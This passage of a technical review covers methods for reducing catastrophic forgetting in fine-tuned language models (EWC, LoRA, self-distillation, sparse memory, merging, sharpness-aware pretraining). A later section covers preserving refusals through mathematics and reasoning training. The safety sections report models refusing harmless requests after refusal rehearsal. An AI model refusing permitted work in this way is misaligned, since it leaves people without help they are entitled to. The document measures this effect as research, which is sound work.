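The distribution p(θ | A) contains everything the old data imply about the weights and serves as the prior for the new training. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights θ*. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* identifies this step as Laplace's method, which fits a bell curve to the peak of a distribution.

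A Gaussian also needs a precision, the inverse of its variance, for each weight. A high precision means that only a narrow range of values fits the old data. EWC uses the Fisher information for this:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average covers old inputs x and answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would change the model's answers a lot. Minus the logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance plus a constant, so the loss becomes

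L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where λ sets how much the old data count. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task pulls both towards 1 with a loss of ½(θ − 1)² each. Their Fisher values are 9 and 0.1, and λ is 1. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

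θ − 1 + Fθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + F)

The important weight settles at 0.10 and the unimportant one at 0.91. A uniform penalty with the same average stiffness, 4.55, would leave both at 0.18. This would be worse for both tasks, raising the new task's loss from 0.41 to 0.67 and the estimated damage to the old task, ½ΣFθ², from 0.09 to 0.15.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network that learned three tasks in turn. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order that differed between tasks. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty protected them but left the network unable to learn the later ones properly. With EWC, it learned all three. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the benefit on similar digit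 tasks, though EWC slightly impaired new learning.

EWC also helped a game-playing system learn several Atari games in sequence. Without it, the system never learned to play more than one. But the system also replayed recent experience from each game and had a few weights reserved for each, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

### The link to KL divergence

The EWC penalty is also an estimate of how far the model's answers to old questions have moved. Let δ = θ − θ* be the change in the weights. For small changes,

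log p_new(y | x) ≈ log p_old(y | x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀhδ

where g is the gradient of log p_old(y | x) with respect to the weights and h is the matrix of its second derivatives. KL(old‖new) is the average of log p_old − log p_new over the old model's answers. The average of g is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must always add up to 1. The average of h is −F, where F is the full Fisher matrix. That leaves

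KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢδᵢ²

The last step keeps only the diagonal of the matrix and ignores interactions between weights. EWC's penalty is therefore roughly λ times the KL divergence on the old data. A developer could measure that divergence directly by replaying old text and comparing probabilities, but EWC compresses it into two stored numbers per weight. (*Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) derives the same penalty from a different KL divergence, between two distributions over the weights.)

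The estimate can be badly wrong for a large change. Suppose a single weight θ determines the probability p that a model names the right capital, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At p = 0.99, θ is 4.6 and its Fisher value is p(1 − p), or 0.0099. If new training lowers θ by 5, the probability falls to 0.40. The true KL divergence is 0.86, but the EWC estimate is only 0.12. The penalty can therefore stay small even when training turns an almost certain correct answer into a probable error.

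### Why language models are a hard case

The Fisher values are averages over the pretraining data, which most developers don't release. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used MMLU exam questions as a substitute. They trained all the weights of Gemma 2 2B to predict Lithuanian web text, and EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks. It also improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian versions.

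This is the best evidence that EWC can work in a language model, but it has gaps. MMLU was itself one of the seven benchmarks, and none of them requires a model to recall an obscure fact without answer options. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of stand-in lacks theoretical justification. They also didn't test a uniform penalty. Without EWC, the model often ended below its original accuracy, so any restraint on overly aggressive training might have helped.

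Calculating the Fisher values exactly is also impractical, because it needs a separate gradient for every possible answer and the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. A faster method samples one answer per question from the model. Many researchers instead use the "empirical Fisher", which uses only the answer given in the data. In the example of the capital, where p = 0.99, that gives (1 − p)², or 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value. A larger λ could compensate if the model knew every fact equally well. But at p = 0.9 the empirical value is a ninth of the true one, so the empirical Fisher gives the best-known facts too little protection relative to the others.

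Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured the effect of such shortcuts on a small image classifier that learned five tasks in turn. Its final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% without EWC. The best λ also varied widely between methods, so a value copied from another paper may work poorly.

Using only the diagonal is a more serious simplification. The full matrix for a model with 1.5 billion weights would have more than two quintillion entries, too many to store. But the discarded entries help show whether a new fact will disturb an old one. In the associative memory described earlier, suppose Milan's key is (0.71, 0.71). One new town has the same key, and another has the perpendicular key (0.71, −0.71). Learning about the first town disturbs Milan as much as possible, while learning about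 the second leaves Milan's scores unchanged. With the full matrix, the penalty is proportional to the squared overlap of the keys, which is 1 for the first town and 0 for the second. With the diagonal alone, it is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both.

Facts also share weights, so a weight that matters for an old fact may be needed for a new one. Obscure facts are protected least, because a fact that appears in one of every million texts adds almost nothing to a weight's average importance, even if the weight matters only for that fact.

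### Small added weights

An adapter leaves every original weight as it was and trains a small set of new ones. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does this by adding a correction to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The factor α scales the correction. At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.78% as many as the 16.8 million in W. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), a rank-16 adapter for a Qwen model with 494 million weights had about 9 million trainable weights.

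The model's answers can still change when W is frozen, because the model calculates them from W′. The low rank limits how many independent changes the adapter can make to a matrix, but not how large they are or which old facts they affect. In the earlier example with Bergadena, a rank-one update was enough to change the answer for Milan to Greece. On average, an arbitrary input would have only 16/4,096 of its squared length in the directions a rank-16 adapter responds to. But training fits those directions to the new examples, and old subjects that resemble those examples lie partly in the same directions. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the adapter acts on every token, so one update can alter behaviour throughout the model.

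LoRA does have an advantage over EWC, because removing BA restores the original model exactly. A developer could switch on a mathematics adapter for mathematics and leave it off for factual questions. This works only if the system can classify questions correctly, and it doesn't help with questions that need both mathematics and factual recall.

LoRA's effect on recall during reasoning training is uncertain. Ma and Hewitt trained an adapter with reinforcement learning and saw recall improve, but they used TriviaQA rather than mathematics. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, it forgot more with LoRA than with a KL penalty on old text. The clearest reason to use LoRA is that it saves computer memory, because it trains fewer weights and common optimisers store extra numbers for each weight they train.

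### Weight penalties against self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues compared these methods directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using the experiment described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new facts and forgot some old ones. The table shows each method at its best setting. The L2 penalty pulls every weight towards its value in an earlier copy of the model, with the same penalty strength for all weights, while weight decay pulls every weight towards zero.

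| Method | Old facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93%, so self-distillation prevented most of the loss, while LoRA and EWC prevented about a third of it. A much stronger EWC penalty kept 86.9% of the old facts but let the model learn only 44.4% of the new ones. With LoRA at rank 16, 81.4% of the old facts were still correct, slightly fewer than at rank 64, so a smaller adapter does not necessarily reduce forgetting.

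Kaplan and colleagues explain the gap with their associative memory model. Learning a new fact does damage by changing the scores of answers to old questions, and a KL penalty limits changes to such scores. The size of a weight update depends on the new fact's key and answer but not on any old key, so penalizing that size restrains harmful and harmless updates equally.

This explanation fits weight decay and the L2 penalty exactly, but only partly fits EWC. EWC's importance values come from old questions, and a full Fisher matrix would account for overlapping keys, but the diagonal version loses much of this information.

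The test also put EWC at a disadvantage. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to Qwen's pretraining data, so they estimated the Fisher values from a sample of the known facts in the training set. The sample did cover the same four kinds of fact as the test, but they used the empirical Fisher, an approximation that is least accurate on facts the model knows well, as it did these. The result shows that EWC does poorly with a reasonable substitute for good Fisher values, but does not show how it would do with good ones. A fairer test would use a model such as OLMo, whose pretraining data are public.

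Self-distillation also has the advantage of needing less storage. EWC stores an old value and a Fisher value for each weight, which comes to 16 billion numbers for a model with 8 billion weights. Self-distillation stores only one frozen copy of the model, though it has to run that copy on every training batch. EWC makes more sense when an organisation can use the old data once but can't keep or share them. A developer who keeps its pretraining text secret could still publish Fisher values alongside the model, so that others could protect the model's important weights without seeing the text.

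### Training only the attention weights

The simplest way to protect weights is not to train them. Kaplan and colleagues did this with the two main parts of a language model: the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
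| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, output side only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, input side only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers, all | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, no new facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training the attention layers alone preserved old facts better than self-distillation did, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. In the table, models that learned more new facts also lost more old ones. Freezing weights seems to protect old facts by preventing new learning, rather than by storing new facts where they are less likely to overwrite old ones.

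That is not a drawback if the training isn't meant to teach facts. On the Alpaca instruction data, the model's accuracy on old facts rose from 81.7% to 86.0% with attention-only training, while it ended at 79.5% with ordinary SFT. Attention-only training produced somewhat worse responses. A judge preferred them to the reference responses 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and about 39% for the untrained model.

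Reinforcement learning on mathematics is another case where a developer wants to teach a skill rather than new facts, and attention-only training adds no overhead. But Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether a model can learn to reason this way. They also contradict themselves about larger models. In an appendix, they write that training all the attention weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting and that only one part of them should change, but their figures for the 1.5-billion-weight model show that training them all worked at least as well.

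### Memory slots that few facts share

If facts interfere because they share weights, a model could store each fact in weights that few other facts use. In the Meta study *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built on an existing design called a memory layer. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots, each holding a key and a value. For each token, the memory layer does four lookups, each finding the 32 keys that best match the model's internal state, and combines their values.

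Training every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

score = (uses of the slot in this batch / all slot uses in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a background sample of pretraining text, and n is the number of those that use the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that accounts for 0.4% of uses in the new batch and appears in two background batches scores 0.023. A slot that accounts for 2% of uses but appears in 950 background batches scores only 0.001. In the main experiment, training changed only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots in each batch.

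The models learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts, one fact at a time, from batches of paraphrases. Their scores on Natural Questions then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory. Sparse memory also did better when models learned from Wikipedia passages. Using the new TriviaQA questions instead of pretraining text as the background for ranking slots led to much more forgetting.

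The percentages make the losses look larger than they were. The comparison models scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions when training had barely changed them, so an 89% fall is a drop of roughly 0.12. Training on one fact at a time is also harsher than reasoning training, which mixes many problems in each batch. The methods also used different optimisers. LoRA forgot less when it used the sparse method's simpler optimiser, but it also learned fewer of the new facts.

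Most models have no memory layers. Goyal and colleagues added them to Qwen2.5-0.5B by replacing three feed-forward layers. This immediately made the model worse, so they repaired it with general instruction data before teaching it new facts. Sparse training then caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't count anything the model lost when they removed the original layers. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* also describes a version that adds memory beside the original layers, which should avoid this loss.

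Sparse memory is most promising for a model that must keep learning new facts. A fact may depend on a few hundred memory slots, and Lin and colleagues found that changing as few as 25 could be enough to teach the model a fact. A way of reasoning probably involves far more of the network. Lin and colleagues name reasoning and coding as the next things to test.

### Averaging old and new weights

Model merging repairs a model after training by mixing its weights with those of the model it came from:

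θ_merged = αθ_before + (1 − α)θ_after

Harmon and colleagues tried this with two reasoning models, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, and with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall, though after merging it got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. For the other two, even a small share of the earlier weights made the results worse, severely so for OpenThinker3-7B.

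Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one because a network multiplies its weights together. Suppose an output is the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Merging is safer when the two models' weights are close. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had drifted too far apart, and note that other researchers often merge eight or more models instead of two.

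Merging needs no further training or old data, so most of the work is testing both reasoning and recall at each mixing ratio. Merging is worth trying after a short training run, but these results give little reason to rely on it after a long one.

### Pretraining a model that is harder to disturb

All these methods begin after pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead changed pretraining so that later updates would do less damage. Near the end of pretraining, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a later change Δ in the weights raises the old loss by about

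½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss in the direction of the change. A change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.1 if it is 20. EWC also relies on curvature, because the Fisher information approximates it near a minimum. EWC steers the change away from sharp directions, while sharpness-aware pretraining makes the directions less sharp.

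Watts and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. In a model with 60 million weights, later training on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM. The model learned code equally well in both cases.

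SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of pretraining. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM for a final 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, this model scored slightly lower than the standard version, averaging 42.9 against 43.2 across a set of benchmarks. But it forgot 31% less after SFT on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. For a fourth dataset, about music, they report less forgetting in their results section but no improvement in their conclusion.

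The two mathematics results are directly relevant to reasoning training, though the benchmark average may hide losses of obscure facts. Watts and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or adapters, but they found that EWC worked better on small models pretrained with SAM than on ordinary ones, so the benefits of the two kinds of protection can add up.

For a developer who is already pretraining a model, doubling the computation for 50 billion of 4 trillion tokens adds little more than 1% to the total. In the small models, raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final period in which the rate is lowered also reduced forgetting, with no extra computation. Both changes could make the base model slightly worse, so a developer who chooses settings by the base model's score alone would tend to reject them.

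## Keeping safety behaviour intact through later fine-tuning

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information. Both behaviours can fade when later post-training teaches something else, even if the new data are harmless. As with forgotten facts, the new training changes weights that the old behaviour depends on. Facts are harder to protect by rehearsal, because a model stores millions of them, while a developer can rehearse refusals with a few hundred examples.

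Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, cite earlier work in which safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a response. This may make refusals easy to lose. For example, a model might open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with the first step of an answer 2% of the time. If mathematics training then raised the score of every solution-like opening by 4, whatever the question, refusals would drop to 47%. Palit and colleagues traced sudden losses of facts to this kind of shared shift.

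A shallow behaviour should also be easy to restore. Ten examples were enough to bring back refusals in Zheng and colleagues' Llama 2 model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a reasoning model. By contrast, if thousands of birthplaces had been deleted from a model, ten examples about painters could not replace them. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that evidence from selected models doesn't show that safety as a whole is a separate filter added on top.

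Honesty is harder to rehearse than refusal, because a model can practise saying "I don't know", but when it should say so depends on what it knows about each subject. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention declined after RLVR in Tülu 3, but most studies of how to preserve safety behaviour test only refusals.

### Harmless training on mathematics, sentiment and code

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested six remedies on LLaMA2-7B. They first aligned the base model with 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. They gave the resulting model harmful requests from three test sets and used a safety classifier to judge its responses. Each cell in the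 table gives the percentage of harmful responses, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Merging | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Distillation of internal states | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
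| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

The last three methods use stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new training data, which is 250 examples for mathematics or sentiment and 500 for code. Dark experience replay, which holds the model's scores on these examples near their old values, lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 of the 500 test problems. Refresh learning also replays the examples, but makes the model partly unlearn each batch before relearning it.

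Gradient projection uses the examples to correct each update. Let g be the gradient on the new data and s the gradient on the safety examples. If g · s is negative, the update would make the model less safe, so the method replaces g with

g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

For example, if g is (3, 1) and s is (−1, 1), then g · s is −2 and ‖s‖² is 2, so the corrected gradient is (2, 2). This is perpendicular to s, so a small step no longer raises the loss on the safety examples.

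Distillation of internal states needs no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's last internal state while the model reads the new mathematics problems. Its success suggests that much of the damage is a broad shift that shows up even on harmless text. However, five of its six figures in the table exactly match those from separate runs in which a tenth of the data was harmful, so one set may be a copy of the other. The 2.8% figure for harmless mathematics also appears in another table, which supports at least that figure.

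Kaplan and colleagues tested EWC on facts without the old data. Here the old safety data were available, but EWC did badly on mathematics. This may be because Fisher values are small for near-certain answers, so EWC would only weakly protect a model that almost always refuses.

The effect on safety also depended on the type of new data. Training on sentiment data did little harm, and models in *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) stayed safe after training on commonsense questions, whichever method the researchers used. Mathematics and code may do more damage because training on them teaches a model to start working on whatever it receives.

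Rehearsing refusals can make a model refuse too much. Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in the runs with harmful data. After mathematics training, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous with dark experience replay, 3.0% with distillation and 1.3% with ordinary SFT. Ordinary SFT is a poor baseline, though, because that model also gave harmful responses to 76.7% of harmful requests. In the same setting, cutting the replay set from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful responses only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

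LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023 and solved only a quarter of the school mathematics problems even after training on them. The training also used short worked solutions, so the results may not apply to current models trained on long reasoning traces.

### Protecting directions instead of single weights

EWC treats each weight separately, but a safety behaviour may depend on combinations of weights. Two methods from 2026 protect such combinations.

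Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from what changes a layer's output. If W is the layer's weight matrix and h is its input, then to a first approximation, and leaving out a scaling factor, the output changes by

W Δh + ΔW h

The first term comes from changes in the input and the second from changes in the weights. The paper's method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), limits both.

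For the weights, CWAC records a layer's inputs while the model refuses harmful requests, then removes the part of each update that would change the layer's output on those inputs. Suppose the recorded inputs all point along (1, 0) and one row of an update is (0.3, 0.5). CWAC changes the row to (0, 0.5), so the layer's output on the harmful requests stays the same. On a mathematics problem with input (0.6, 0.8), the new row still changes the output by 0.4, compared with 0.58 for the original row.

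CWAC constrains the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, few of which are active at once. A penalty keeps the features linked to refusal close to their original values on harmful requests. The weight and activation constraints overlap, because a layer's input changes only if weights in earlier layers change. The activation constraint still helps, probably because the weight constraint covers only one matrix in each layer.

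After mathematics training, harmful responses were much rarer with CWAC than with ordinary SFT:

| Model | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, CWAC | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.2% | 12.5% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 7.2% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.8% | 25.6% | 72.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4% | 8.4% | 87.6% | 89.5% |

The protection was weaker in a separate test of learning rates, where CWAC's harmful-response rate rose from 35% to 68% as the rate increased.

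*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, which rewrites the weights in new coordinates and then freezes some of those coordinates. For example, if refusals depend on the sum of two weights, a developer can use the sum and the difference as coordinates, then freeze the sum and train the difference. Freezing one of the original weights wouldn't protect the sum, because training could still change the other.

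To find suitable coordinates, Kim and colleagues record a layer's inputs on safety examples in a matrix H. They factor HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activity they account for. They rewrite the layer's weights W in these coordinates as WU, freeze the 10% that most affect the loss on safety examples, and train the rest.

They tested each model with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusals). After mathematics training with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 20.8% of the time and scored 41.2% in mathematics. With WSR-Tune, it complied 6.9% of the time and scored 39.0%. Most of the safety gain came from freezing, since freezing important weights in the original coordinates reduced compliance to 9.2%, with a mathematics score of 40.4%. Qwen2.5-7B complied only 3.6% of the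 time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7% with WSR-Tune.

Only comparisons within each study mean much, so these figures are weak evidence that newer models lose less safety. After ordinary training on the same mathematics dataset, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses 55.4% of the time in Peng and colleagues' test and 5.4% of the time in Kim and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues used a classifier to judge responses, while Kim and colleagues checked whether responses began with a refusal phrase. The training settings and harmful requests also differed.

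Protecting directions is better suited to refusals than to facts, because harmful requests use relatively few directions. Kim and colleagues found that a small number of directions account for most of a layer's activity on safety examples. But a layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, and facts about a million subjects could use all of them, leaving none free for new learning.

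Merging is simpler and needs no safety data. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on reasoning, medicine, code or tool use, then averaged each model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This often brought harmful responses close to their original level while preserving the new skill. It also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama-3-8B had lost. They trained with LoRA, so the two sets of weights were probably close. Harmon and colleagues had much less success merging reasoning models, whose weights may have moved further from the originals.

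### Refusals after reasoning training

Reasoning training can weaken refusals even in larger models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with three models made from it by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions. The reasoning models did so for 29.5% (LIMO), 50.7% (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) and 60.4% (s1.1-32B).

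Part of such a rise can come from writing a reasoning trace rather than from changes in the weights. Latif and colleagues switched on reasoning in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and unsafe final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest rise was not statistically significant.

Latif and colleagues also tested 12 released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its Instruct and Think versions went through SFT, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

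| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct after all stages | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think after all stages | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL-Zero on mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |

SFT produced most of the safe behaviour, and the Instruct version later lost some of it. DPO increased unsafe answers in both versions, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, then reduced them on SORRY-Bench. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone hardly changed the base model's average safety, but that model had few refusals to lose. The Think version was less safe than the Instruct version at each stage, but their training data also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

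### What safety training costs

Safety training can also damage other abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in OpenLLaMA-3B. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write responses that people would prefer. In the paper's main version, the model repeatedly generated several responses and trained on the best one. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse, while its common sense improved and then declined. Training on the model's own text, known as on-policy data, therefore did not prevent the loss.

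Lin and colleagues found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance than nearly all the alternatives, including LoRA and penalties on weight changes. Averaging also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when they replayed four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suggest replay did worse because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

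Safety training can severely reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, and Xie and colleagues ran similar experiments on the 7-billion-weight version of s1.1. The table gives average accuracy on reasoning tests and the percentage of harmful answers. The two studies used different reasoning tests.

| Model | Safety examples | Reasoning | Harmful |
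|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B | Refusals with short traces | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | Refusals with long traces | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| s1.1-7B | Refusals with short traces | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| s1.1-7B | The same, reworded by the model | 48.7 | 1.9 |

Refusals with short, fixed traces nearly eliminated harmful answers but greatly reduced reasoning accuracy, perhaps because the model also learned to stop reasoning early on mathematics. For the last row, Xie and colleagues first had s1.1-7B rewrite the same traces and refusals in its own words. This recovered 30 of the 39 points of reasoning accuracy lost, which fits earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on text close to what they would write. For another safety dataset, rewording raised reasoning accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

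LoRA can also reduce the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three distilled R1 models with 7 to 14 billion weights on refusals. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy in mathematics, science and code close to the original. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough. Full fine-tuning made much more complex changes, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

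In a simplified linear model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that the damage to the old ability is at most roughly proportional to

(adapter rank − rank the new task needs) / effective dimension of the old ability

If refusals need rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, the ratio is 0.03 for an ability spread over 100 dimensions but 1 for an ability spread over three. The paper argues that refusing is simple and reasoning is complex, so LoRA can add the first with little harm to the second. As the theory predicts, LoRA was less effective at preserving instruction following, presumably a simpler ability, in a small model without reasoning training. The proof assumes that the old and new tasks depend on perpendicular inputs, which may not be true of real models.

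The theory may also explain why LoRA prevented only about a third of the forgetting when Kaplan and colleagues taught a model thousands of new facts. Learning that many facts requires many independent changes to the model, while learning to refuse requires few. The reasoning tests here did not measure closed-book recall, so it is unclear whether LoRA safety training also preserves factual recall.

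Safety training is possible without gradients. At each step, Latif and colleagues created 30 slightly altered copies of VibeThinker-3B, scored their responses, and moved the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies while pulling them back towards their starting values. With 30 training prompts, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. The result comes from a single training run, and the same AI model scored the responses in both training and testing. They didn't measure needless refusals.

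### How developers order the stages

DeepSeek used R1's final reinforcement learning stage to make the model less harmful while continuing to train its reasoning. Huang and colleagues based their two-stage procedure on this order, but their safety stage contained only safety examples. Their 31-point loss therefore shows the risk of training on refusals alone and does not estimate the loss from DeepSeek's method.

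OLMo 3 learned much of its safety behaviour during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before reinforcement learning. The later training therefore risks weakening its refusals, while DeepSeek's order risks weakening reasoning. Mixing safety and reasoning data reduces both risks, because each update is then optimised for both.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes mixing furthest. After a short round of SFT on safety reasoning, it combines harmful requests, reasoning problems and ordinary requests in each reinforcement learning update. It also reverses the roles in the gradient projection described above, removing any part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights. The mathematical guarantee covers only small steps, so losses in reasoning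 could still build up over a long run.

None of these studies measures safety, factual recall and calibration together. Xie and colleagues come closest on knowledge, reporting scores on two sets of multiple-choice science and general questions alongside their safety scores, but they did not test calibration. OpenAI's o3 system card includes SimpleQA results, but only for finished models, not for the stages of training.

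Separate tests can mislead, because needless refusals lower a recall score without any loss of knowledge and can also pass for better abstention.

Researchers could fill this gap inexpensively by giving all 12 OLMo 3 checkpoints the same TriviaQA questions, with and without a reasoning trace, and recording correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and stated confidence. Combined with Latif and colleagues' safety results, these data would show at which stages refusals, recall and calibration change, and whether they change together.
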